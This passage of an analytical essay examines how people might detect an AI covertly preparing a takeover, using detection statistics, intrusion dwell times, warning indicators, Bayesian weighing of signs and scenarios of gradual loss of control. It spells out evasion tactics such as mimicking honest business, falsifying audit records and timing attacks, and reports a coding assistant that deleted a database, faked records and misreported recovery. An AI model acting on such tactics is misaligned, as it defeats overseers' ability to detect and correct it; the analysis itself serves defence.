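A more cautious review from October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. The review covered systems only up to mid-2025, before most of the rise from 6% to 81%, so its rating doesn't contradict the newer results. It also notes that researchers may have no responsible way to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a self-copying AI onto the internet to measure its doubling time.

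AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. That affects how likely an attack is, but not H. An analyst should no longer assume that the copying step would delay an AI that did try for long. How many machines it could find and how long it could keep them are much less certain.

### What it costs to turn back

Suppose copies of the AI have already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) looks at three last-resort measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

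| Measure | Why it might fail | Damage it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground | Buildings shield the computers inside, and covering a tenth of the world's land strongly enough would take about 150 explosions | Wrecked power grids, and possibly nuclear retaliation from states that take it for a first strike |
| Shutting down the internet | It has no central switch, and a capable AI might find other routes | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and industry, and to the clean-up itself |
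| AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or use up its computing power | Nobody has built them, and controls strict enough to keep them safe might make them too weak to win | Unintended consequences, including a second AI that people can't control |

Vermeer thinks none of these options is likely to be reliable, though the AI programs look relatively more promising. An internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and somebody would still have to remove it. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about containment in general: if people restore the networks before removing the AI, it is no longer contained. They could replace the networks and computers or leave them disconnected, but he doubts that they would, because a hidden AI would probably stay quiet and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect.

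Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is impossible. An analyst can make the same distinction by giving each remedy its own date. In the doubling example, an ordinary sweep of 1,000 hosts works until day 30. If emergency powers let the government cut off 100,000 hosts, H would be 50 days. The extra 20 days help only if someone is willing to cut off hospitals and banks along with the AI.

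The drastic remedy may also take longer to approve. If the ordinary sweep takes 15 days to agree and carry out, defenders must recognise the attack by day 15. If ministers need 40 days to agree on and carry out the emergency cut-off, defenders must recognise the attack by day 10, even though H is longer. Vermeer recommends planning and coordinating such measures before a crisis. If that cut the 40 days to 20, the deadline would move to day 30. Gruetzemacher adds that stronger food, medicine and power supplies would make officials more willing to order a shutdown, because fewer people would suffer from it.

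## How to estimate when an attack would be noticed

The calculations so far used an assumed detection time, such as a mean of 20 days. An analyst can estimate it either by working out how quickly evidence of the attack would build up, or by looking at how long similar things have stayed hidden in other fields. Both methods have serious faults, but different ones, so each is a useful check on the other.

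### How quickly evidence builds up

Suppose the freight company's accounts contain about 50 unexplained entries a day, from causes such as refunds and typing errors. The agent's secret purchases add a few more. No single entry reveals the agent, and on many days the count is still below the usual 50. But if the purchases continue, the total excess eventually becomes too large to explain by chance.

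The statistician E. S. Page published a method for spotting this kind of change in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), a paper on factory quality control. Each day, the company works out how many times more likely that day's count would be during an attack than on an ordinary day, and takes the logarithm of that ratio. It adds the result to a running total, which tends to rise during an attack and fall otherwise. The total never goes below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later attack. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold.

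Gary Lorden proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that no method does much better than this when false alarms are rare. The average delay, even if the attack starts at the worst possible moment, is roughly:

Delay = ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

The information, measured in *nats*, is the average amount each observation adds to the running total during an attack. Evidence worth one nat multiplies the odds that an attack is under way by about 2.7, and evidence worth 0.1 nats multiplies them by about 1.1. If the company accepts one false alarm in 1,000 days, it needs ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. That takes about 69 days at 0.1 nats a day and 690 days at 0.01 nats a day.

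Both figures are too high, because one false alarm in 1,000 days isn't rare enough for the formula to be accurate. When each day's evidence is weak, random variation also takes a long time to add up to a false alarm, so the company can use a lower threshold. A closer approximation, for a steady signal in random noise, gives about 37 days and 170 days.

| Extra entries a day, on top of 50 | Information per day | Delay by Lorden's formula | Closer approximation |
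|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 nats | 7 days | 6 days |
| 3.2 | 0.1 nats | 69 days | 37 days |
| 1 | 0.01 nats | 690 days | 170 days |

The information shrinks roughly with the square of the excess, so an agent that makes a tenth as many purchases reveals only about a hundredth as much per day. It makes about 60 purchases before the alarm goes off if it makes ten a day, and about 170 if it makes one a day. Hurrying is therefore riskier than in the earlier constant-rate example, because leaving twice as many traces would cut the detection time by more than half instead of only halving it.

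The constant-rate formula also overstates the chance of noticing a short attack, because it allows for recognition on the first day, before weak evidence has had time to add up. If evidence accumulates at 0.1 nats a day, a five-day attack has well under a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, while a constant rate with the same 37-day mean would give 13%.

The company can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. Allowing one every 100 days instead of one every 1,000 cuts the delay from 37 days to 17. A second, independent source of evidence as good as the first would cut it from 37 days to 22 without adding false alarms. If the company runs 1,000 agents and still wants only one false alarm in 1,000 days across all of them, each agent's alarm can go off falsely only once in a million days, and the delay rises to about 105 days.

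The calculation assumes that the company knows what ordinary days and attack days look like, that one day's count doesn't affect the next, and that the traces begin at full strength and stay there. These assumptions rarely hold for real accounts. Unexplained entries may bunch at the end of the month, which causes more false alarms than the calculation allows for. A detector that counts purchases also misses an agent that borrows computing power from a colleague's project. If the agent's activity looks just like ordinary work, the information is close to zero and the delay has no upper limit.

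Somani and colleagues point out that people can run and modify openly available models with little oversight, so the developer of such a model may have no logs in which to find and count attacks.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Network security has the best records of real detection delays. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the targeted attacks that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. SecurityWeek reported that the median was 146 days in 2015, 10 in 2023, and 11 in 2024.

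The victims' own staff found the first evidence in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders told them in another 34%. In the remaining 14%, the attackers announced themselves. That share was 44% in ransomware cases, where attackers have to contact the victim to be paid. An AI preparing covertly would have no such reason to reveal itself, so cases where the attackers did so shouldn't count as evidence that defenders would find it quickly.

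Spies are a better comparison. The median time to detection was 122 days both for espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs under false identities. These workers are perhaps the closest human equivalent of a misaligned AI agent, because their employers give them access and expect to see them use it. Intrusions that used a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average.

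Attackers often installed BRICKSTORM on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software, so defenders got almost no information from where the intruder was, however closely they watched everything else. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that companies that keep logs for only 90 days can't see how such an intruder first got in. Some recorded dwell times may therefore be too short, because they start from the oldest surviving evidence.

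Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, so the time could have risen even if defenders found each kind of attacker as quickly as before. A change in the mix of attackers could also explain part of the long fall since 2015, if more of the later attackers were extortionists.

A more serious problem is that Mandiant's cases include only intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose 100 intrusions begin and defenders eventually discover 60. The published median is the time by which they had found 30. The median for all 100 is the time by which they had found 50, which could be much longer. If they discover only 40, the median for all 100 doesn't exist, because most of the intrusions are never found. Nobody knows which example is closer to reality, so 14 days can serve only as the typical delay for intrusions that somebody found.

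A company can avoid this problem by staging its own attacks. Mandiant recommends having testers imitate real intruders and timing how long the security team takes to detect and respond to them. The testers know about every attack, including those the team never notices. However, they can test only the kinds of attack they think of, and the measured times will be too short if the security team knows a test is coming.

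### How far a new virus would spread first

The number of people who catch a pathogen before anyone notices it is the more useful measure of delay. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, monitors wastewater for viruses that spread widely before they make people ill. It sequences the genetic material in the water without choosing targets in advance, then uses computers to search the results for signs of something new.

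Very little of that material comes from any one virus, so the system has to sequence an enormous amount. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* (2025) estimates that the Observatory would typically need three runs a week on a large sequencing machine to flag a virus that people shed as they do influenza A before it had infected about 2% of the people in the monitored areas. A $3 million grant paid for an expansion to roughly that scale.

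The Observatory is part of CASPER, a network that has sampled wastewater at 27 sites in nine US states. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes 1,206 of its samples, from areas with 13 million people in total. Two percent of that population is 260,000 people. An outbreak that began with one person would take about 54 days to reach that number if it doubled every three days, or about 126 days if it doubled every week.

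Health workers couldn't trace and isolate 260,000 people, so a flag at 2% would come too late to contain the outbreak that way. It could still come early enough to protect most of the population until there is a vaccine or enough protective equipment. That protection is closer to the Observatory's aim of reducing the worst effects of a pandemic.

The 2% is an estimate from a model, since the system hasn't been tested against a new engineered virus. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* explains that the group estimates sensitivity by comparing the share of a known virus in sewage with figures for how many people had it. That share varies by orders of magnitude between studies, even for the same virus at the same level of infection, so the amount of sequencing needed to catch a new virus at 2%, and therefore the cost, is similarly uncertain.

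Some results with known viruses are encouraging. SecureBio (2026) reports that CASPER detected measles from a single case in an area of more than a million people, and has detected it 21 times since. But the group doesn't know how many cases the system missed, which is the same gap as in the data on intruders. *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System* compared wastewater with reported COVID-19 cases in 281 US counties and found that wastewater gave four to six days' notice of an outbreak.

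Slow processing can use up a lead of that size. As of March 2026, CASPER's fastest time from taking a sample to notifying health officials was seven days. In that time, infections that double every three days grow about fivefold. SecureBio hopes to reach five days and eventually three, when infections would only have doubled. More money would probably improve both speed and coverage. IFP, a think tank, proposes that the US government spend up to $100 million a year on a national system.

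### From a visible sign to recognition

After an alarm appears, somebody still has to understand what it means. The classic study of this step is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). By 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one sent that September in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay within Pearl Harbor. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and plenty of other evidence pointed to an attack in Southeast Asia or on the Soviet Union, so the meaning of the message seemed obvious only after the attack. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had the relevant signals but couldn't pick them out from the irrelevant ones.

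The same thing happened on the morning of the attack. A destroyer reported firing on a submarine near the harbour about an hour before the first bombs fell. The navy had received many false submarine reports, so the fleet's commander waited for confirmation. At 7:02, two radar operators saw a large group of aircraft approaching and reported it. The officer who took their call thought the aircraft were American bombers due from California. The bombing began at about 7:55.

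In *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991), David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disagreed with Wohlstetter's diagnosis. No message the Americans intercepted mentioned a plan to attack Pearl Harbor, so Kahn thought better analysis wouldn't have revealed one. Defenders who accept Wohlstetter's account should put their effort into sorting the evidence they already have, while Kahn's account is a reason to collect more. Kahn is probably right about the diplomatic messages, but the radar report fits Wohlstetter's account better, because the operators had seen the attacking aircraft and the warning still went no further.

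Wohlstetter's study is also a reason for caution when estimating detection time from past attacks. Someone who knows how an attack ended can find signs in the records that look unmistakable. To judge whether anyone could have recognised them at the time, the analyst has to count the similar signs that were not followed by an attack. This applies equally to submarine reports and to the warnings that OpenAI missed in 2026.

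Better detectors can make this step harder by producing more to check. As SecureBio sequenced more wastewater, its software flagged so many results that they threatened to overwhelm the human reviewers. It now uses AI models for the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the human workload by about 80%. A company could use AI in the same way to review alerts about its agents, provided it has good reason to trust the reviewing AI.

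Reviewing only the alerts that look serious would also be risky. In many criminal break-ins, one group gets into a network and passes the access to another, which does the real damage. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. This is sensible, but it means investigating many more alerts that turn out to be nothing.

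### Warning levels for loss of control

Defenders can save time by agreeing in advance on what would worry them. Intelligence agencies have done this since the early Cold War, when they drew up lists of things that an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method to AI. Their report, published in February by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, distinguishes an *indicator*, which is a behaviour to watch for, from an *indication*, which is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

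| Indicator | Behaviour to watch for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other aims while appearing to be aligned |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting computing power, access or human help beyond what people have allowed |
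| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned after release |

Unauthorised resource acquisition is probably the most useful of these signs for noticing a secret attack, because it can leave evidence outside anything the AI writes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permissions and attempts to move data out. Scheming and deception are less reliable signs, because an AI that is better at them will leave less evidence. Goal misgeneralisation and drift can happen without an attack.

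The report lists examples of all seven, from laboratory experiments to products in use. In one, from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database and created more than 4,000 fake user records. It then wrongly told its user that the deletion couldn't be reversed, which delayed the recovery. The incident shows that an AI's false account of events can slow defenders down even after they have seen the damage, though it wasn't an attempt to take power.

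The indications feed into five warning levels above a baseline of zero, at which nobody has observed any:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
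| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrective measures that no longer work, with large-scale harm |

Verma writes in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but may start to lose that ability at Level 4. If so, the critical detection point falls at Level 3 or earlier, and an organisation that responds slowly may have to act at Level 2. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that, at the highest levels, there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain the AI. They take no position on which level applies today.

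The levels track the general state of AI better than the progress of one attack. They rise as people notice more incidents in more places, so an AI that prepares in secret doesn't raise them. The world could be at Level 2 when such an AI passes the point of no return. The levels also have no times attached, so an analyst can't get a detection time from them. They would be most useful for shortening response time, if governments and companies agreed beforehand on what each would do at each level.

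*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, December 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. That summer, AI agents had broken out of tests and reached real systems, and the companies responded by tightening containment. Verma objects that people can't contain what they can't see. Statistics support this concern, because when evidence is weak, a more capable AI that leaves half as many traces gives defenders only about a quarter as much information per day of watching. Defenders may be able to make up the difference by using better AI of their own to combine many logs that nobody had time to read before, but only where logs are kept.

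### An estimate for one agent

If the point of no return is day 90, the freight company has to recognise the attack by day 75. Suppose the agent's first purchase appears in the accounts on day 20, and staff need three days to understand an alarm. If the agent makes 3.2 purchases a day, the alarm goes off on average 37 days after the first purchase appears, so detection time is about 60 days. It is about 29 days at ten purchases a day and about 193 at one a day.

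The company doesn't know how many purchases the agent will make each day, but it may be able to estimate how many the attack needs. An agent that makes one purchase a day can make only 70 between day 20 and day 90. If 70 are enough, the agent can keep to that rate, and the company will probably notice far too late. If the attack needs 500, the agent has to average more than seven a day, and detection time falls to about 34 days.

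That estimate holds only if the agent has to spread its purchases evenly through these accounts. It could make fewer, larger purchases or charge them to another company. The North Korean workers' median of 122 days is a reason to suspect that an insider would find a workaround like these. If detection took 122 days, the freight company would be 47 days too late.

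## How to recognise preparation that looks like ordinary business

Even if the freight company noticed every purchase its agent made, it would still have to work out what the purchases were for. The agent's job is to run data centres, which normally involves buying computing capacity.

Successful companies also collect most of the things that would help an attacker take power, including money, computing power, factories, robots, research, contacts and legal authority. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) lists tasks that can give significant power to whoever does them very well, including scientific research, engineering, persuasion and political strategy. Companies want AI systems that are good at most of these tasks, so an AI that has gained a lot of money and influence may just be good at its job.

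A foothold can also be an ordinary commercial arrangement. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment, data-centre space and network ties in the United States. One of their networks appeared on routes to the servers of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. That is a reason to look harder, but the equipment alone proves little, because telecoms companies everywhere rent space in data centres.

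### How much an ambiguous sign can prove

Suppose that one in 10,000 AI agents doing this kind of work is secretly preparing an attack, and that 60% of attackers buy extra computing capacity, compared with 20% of honest agents. Among 10,000 agents, about 2,000 honest ones buy extra capacity, and the one attacker has a 60% chance of doing so. The chance that any particular buyer is the attacker is therefore 0.6 in about 2,000, or about 3 in 10,000.

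Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent is preparing an attack than if it is honest. Here it is three, so the odds rise from 1:9,999 to 3:9,999.

Several independent signs can make a much stronger case, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Starting from one in 10,000, an analyst would need this many:

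| Likelihood ratio of each sign | Signs needed to pass 50% | Signs needed to pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 11 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 |

An analyst needn't wait until the estimated probability that an agent is preparing an attack reaches 50% before investigating. Suppose the analyst starts with an estimate of one in 10,000, then sees four signs that are each three times as likely if the agent is preparing an attack as if it isn't. The estimate rises only to 0.8%, but that may be enough to justify reading the agent's records. Someone who starts from one in 10,000 needs nine of these signs to pass 50%, while someone who starts from one in 100 needs five, so two analysts can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether the agent is likely to be preparing an attack.

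Signs of preparation are often less independent than they look. A fast-growing company buys servers, hires lawyers and uses more electricity because it is growing. If fast growth is three times as likely under preparation as under ordinary business, and the other signs follow from growth, then all the signs together still have a likelihood ratio of three.

Analysts can also easily forget to count the signs that are missing. In the example, 40% of attackers and 80% of honest agents don't buy extra capacity, so not buying it halves the odds that an agent is an attacker. Suppose an analyst checks nine signs of this kind and finds five. Counting only those five gives a 2.4% probability that the agent is an attacker, while counting the four missing signs as well lowers it to about 0.15%.

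The false-alarm rate, the share of honest agents that show a sign, limits how strongly the sign can indicate an attacker. If 20% of honest agents show it, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 5, even if every attacker shows it. If only 1% of honest agents do, the ratio can reach 100.

An attacker's obvious strategy is therefore to collect what honest businesses also collect and avoid anything those businesses rarely do. If attackers cut their rate of extra purchases from 60% to 20%, the purchases no longer provide any evidence, and the detection-delay formula gives no upper limit on the delay. However many acquisitions defenders record, they can't use them to distinguish an attacker that follows this strategy perfectly from an honest business.

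### How Volt Typhoon used ordinary tools

Human attackers already make preparation look like ordinary business. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) describes how Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, began gaining access to critical infrastructure on Guam and the US mainland in mid-2021. Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance publicly exposed it about two years later, in May 2023. Some of the intrusions were probably older. In February 2024, the NSA announced the joint advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (NSA, 2024), which mentions signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

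The group used "living off the land", which means using tools already on a network instead of bringing in malicious software. Administrators use the same tools every day, so a record of their use is only weak evidence of an intrusion, with a likelihood ratio close to one.

The group's purpose was easier to infer from its choice of targets. According to the advisory, its targets and behaviour didn't fit ordinary espionage. A water utility has few secrets worth years of effort, but access to one would be very useful to someone who wanted to cut off the water. US agencies concluded that the group was positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict, according to a fact sheet from the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA, 2024). An analyst can similarly ask whether a given kind of access would be useful for the job an AI agent is supposed to be doing.

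Volt Typhoon's campaign continued after it was exposed. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on research that traced a three-year operation. According to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), the group had used a constantly changing set of hijacked devices to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. By then, the defenders knew who the attacker was and roughly how it worked, but they would know neither about a misaligned AI they had never suspected.

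Volt Typhoon is an imperfect precedent because its members had no right to be on those networks, so a single confirmed intrusion was enough to show that something was wrong. An AI agent may have permission to use every system it accesses, in which case its presence there would not be evidence of a problem.

### Accounts in which nothing looks wrong until late

Several well-known accounts of AI catastrophe describe a world that seems to be doing well until people discover they can't change course. Only some involve an AI that hides its aims.

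Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes AI systems that get very good at whatever people can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, so automated law enforcement eventually hides its failures and suppresses complaints. Companies deliver profits by manipulating customers. People fix the first problems by choosing better measures, but the systems become too complicated for this to keep working. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while. The warning signs can disappear without any system having a secret plan, because the systems are optimising the figures in which those signs would have appeared.

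The scenario in Part II of Christiano's "What failure looks like" requires something like a scheming AI. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would score well because good performance is a way to get influence. They would start by providing useful services and sensible advice. Once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, these systems would have less reason to behave well. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may not see a medium-sized failure that warns them before the large one.

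In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano considers an AI that disables a server and is then trained not to. It might learn to behave, or to misbehave only when nobody will be able to correct it. He says he doesn't know which lesson training would teach. If it teaches the second, each correction removes a sign that defenders could have used.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines a "production web" of automated companies. Companies first let AI manage their staff because those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies then trade mostly with one another, and they stop using banks because banks are too slow. Auditors learn little from the records that remain. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies have harmed consumers, and even the companies' own directors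 can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

In Critch's fastest version, automated organisations have deals with almost every major company by day 150. They later give away houses and food, and governments react more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the change looks like good news. Competition between the companies is enough to cause all of this without any AI planning it.

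An AI chief executive that really served its shareholders might warn them what this was leading to, but the warning would come too late if, to keep pace with competitors, the board had already given up regular meetings with the AI. A board that heard the warning in time would still need its competitors to slow down too.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call their version "gradual disempowerment". Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to serve them. This doesn't require a scheming AI either, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

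| Account | What people see as they lose control | Does it need a scheming AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising what people can measure | Improving figures for profit, safety and satisfaction | No |
| Influence-seeking systems | Useful services, with occasional failures | Yes |
| Production web | Cheap goods from companies that nobody can audit | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI doing more of the work, and institutions needing people less | No |

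In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson writes that economists have spent decades studying what happens when people hire agents whose interests differ from their own. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are usually modest. Hanson sees no support in this work for the idea that smarter agents are more dangerous. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't determine how dangerous an agent is. But he also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions and easy coordination among agents, and a misaligned AI that works in secret through many copies of itself would meet both.

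*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the capital, so they would still receive most of the income even if AI did all the work. If the AIs were honest, the owners could also ask whether they were about to lose control. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with most of the power. The post also argues that gradual problems can wait, because people will understand them better as they develop. Waiting is reasonable only if no AI is sabotaging people's efforts to understand the problems. An AI secretly preparing an attack would benefit from the delay, because its preparations could look like a gradual problem.

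In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People have fought over new technology before and sometimes changed its direction. Such resistance could give defenders more time, even if the people resisting were wrong about what the AI was doing. But it has to come early. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, and the governments find they would have to fight a civil war to do it.

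The accounts without a schemer also matter to a defender looking for a deliberate attack, because they describe changes that would make honest companies look more like attackers. If nobody can audit any company in the production web, being unable to audit one of them is no longer evidence against it. Signs that are useful now may therefore lose their value as companies automate, so defenders should measure a sign's false-alarm rate again each time they rely on it.

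### What honest business does not need

An analyst should first work out roughly what the AI's assigned job requires. The useful evidence is whatever the AI has or does beyond that, and four things are worth looking for: hidden ownership, unexplained spare capacity, concealed communication and resistance to audit.

All four also occur in honest companies. In the 1960s, Disney bought about 27,000 acres of Florida through companies with unrelated names so that landowners wouldn't learn who was buying and raise their prices. As for spare capacity, Jonathan Koomey and Jon Taylor found in 2015 that about 30% of the servers in their sample had done no useful work for at least six months. In most cases, their owners had forgotten about them.

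The false-alarm rates below are rough guesses for AI agents in a well-run company. A company should replace them with its own rates by counting how many of its ordinary agents show each sign.

| Sign | Guessed false-alarm rate | Usual innocent reason | How an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ownership | 5% | Privacy, or keeping prices down | Use assets that its employer openly owns |
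| Unexplained spare capacity | 25% | Forgotten or over-ordered servers | Give the capacity ordinary work until it is needed |
| Concealed communication | 1% | Badly documented software | Agree on a plan early, so that copies rarely need to talk |
| Resistance to audit | 10% | Overwork or confidentiality rules | Cooperate, but give the auditors false records |

The sign has to be defined narrowly for these rates to make sense. Almost all internet traffic is encrypted, so encryption alone doesn't count as concealed communication. A channel between two agents that nobody approved, and that neither agent mentions when asked, is much rarer.

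Suppose an agent shows all four signs, the signs are independent, and every attacker would show them. The likelihood ratios are then 20, 4, 100 and 10, which multiply to 80,000 and raise the estimated probability that the agent is an attacker from one in 10,000 to 89%. If attackers show each sign only half the time, each ratio is half as large and the estimate is 33%. In that case only one attacker in 16 would show all four signs, so a company that waited for all four would miss most attackers.

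At 33%, the agent is still probably innocent, and a public accusation could do damage. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to. The analyst needs a way to learn more without causing a panic.

One way is to make requests that would barely inconvenience an honest agent but would seriously disrupt an attacker's preparation. The freight company could tell its agent to return all spare computing capacity for a week, or to move its work to different machines on an hour's notice. An attacker would have to give up part of its reserves or invent a reason to keep them. The company can make these requests of every agent at random times, so they need not reveal which agents it suspects.

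The attacker might comply every time, in which case the test wouldn't detect it but would still slow the attack down. Most ways of avoiding a sign also hinder the attacker. If the agent gives its spare machines ordinary work, it has to interrupt that work when the attack begins, and somebody may notice. Copies that never talk to each other can't easily change the plan when something goes wrong. Defenders may therefore gain time before the point of no return even by watching for a sign that the attacker can avoid.

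False records are harder to deal with, especially if AI systems do the auditing. Christiano expects AIs to eventually do most of the monitoring of other AIs, because people won't understand the work well enough or be fast enough. Auditors should compare the agent's records with ones it can't change, such as a supplier's invoices or an electricity meter. An attacker that has to deceive outside companies as well as its employer has more chances to make a mistake.

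### Whether a large secret project would leak

A common reason for optimism is that preparing to take over a country, let alone the world, sounds like a big project, and somebody involved in a big secret project usually talks.

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used three real conspiracies that had been uncovered to estimate that each person who knows a secret has at least about a four in a million chance of exposing it in a year. At that rate, a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would almost certainly have come out within four years. But a plot with 2,500 people would have about a 5% chance of exposure in five years and about 0.25% in 90 days. With ten people, the five-year chance would be 0.02%.

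Grimes deliberately chose a low rate and left out discovery by outsiders, so real secrets probably come out faster than he estimated. But he could study only conspiracies that had been exposed, which may have made his estimate too high. The calculation is still useful because it depends on how many people know the secret and for how long. An AI could run a very large project while almost no people knew its purpose, because its own copies would do the planning, and builders and suppliers would see only ordinary orders that were paid for on time.

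The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, and the public found out only after the United States had used one. But the secret reached the Soviet Union through spies. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. The people who detected the project early were mostly those already looking for signs of a bomb.

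A leak can also come too late. A newspaper identified Disney as the mystery buyer in October 1965, when the company already had most of the land it wanted.

The argument is stronger if the AI needs help from outsiders. Christiano points out that when a single AI misbehaves, other AIs can oppose it or report it to people. They would stay quiet only if they shared its aims or expected it to win. If the defenders' AIs are honest, the attacker risks being reported every time it asks one of them for help. It also takes that risk when it sends a contractor a strange order. Defenders can raise the risk by giving AIs and contractors somewhere to report what they have seen, and by making sure somebody reads the reports.

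## When a hidden attacker would choose to act

An attacker that stays hidden can choose when to act, so it partly controls the time to irreversible harm. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this choice for governments in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). Spies, cracked codes and new weapons can all surprise an enemy, but using one may reveal it, so a leader has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany mostly harmless information through captured spies so that the Germans would later believe the spies' false reports about where the Allies would land on D-Day.

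Axelrod illustrates the problem with a game in which a die sets the stakes and waiting costs money. A player who acts on every roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, but waiting for a six loses $3 on average. The best policy is to wait for high stakes, but not the highest.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose a misaligned AI would attack only on occasions that arise in one month out of 100. It would have an 89% chance of not attacking in a given year, so a clean year raises the odds that the AI is honest by a factor of only about 1.1. A clean record on such occasions would be much better evidence, but they are rare.

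### What a hidden advantage is worth

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model when to use a secret way into an enemy's computers, which they call a resource. They describe a resource with two probabilities. *Stealth* (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. *Persistence* (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker doesn't use it.

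The attacker sets a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. The resource's value to the attacker is then:

V = pG ÷ [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do. The discount rate, w, is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev set w at 0.9 and again use the roll of a die to set the stakes.

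Suppose persistence is 0.9 and stealth is 0.45. If the attacker waits for a roll of three or higher, p is 2/3 and G is 4.5, so V is 3 ÷ 0.46, or about 6.5. Acting on every roll gives a V of 5.9. If persistence is 0.1 and stealth is 0.05, the resource will probably stop working whatever the attacker does, so acting on every roll is better.

| Persistence | Stealth | Value if used on every roll | Value if saved for 3 or higher |
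|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | **5.9** | **6.5** (best) |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | **3.7** (best) | **3.2** |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | **3.8** | **4.3** (best) |
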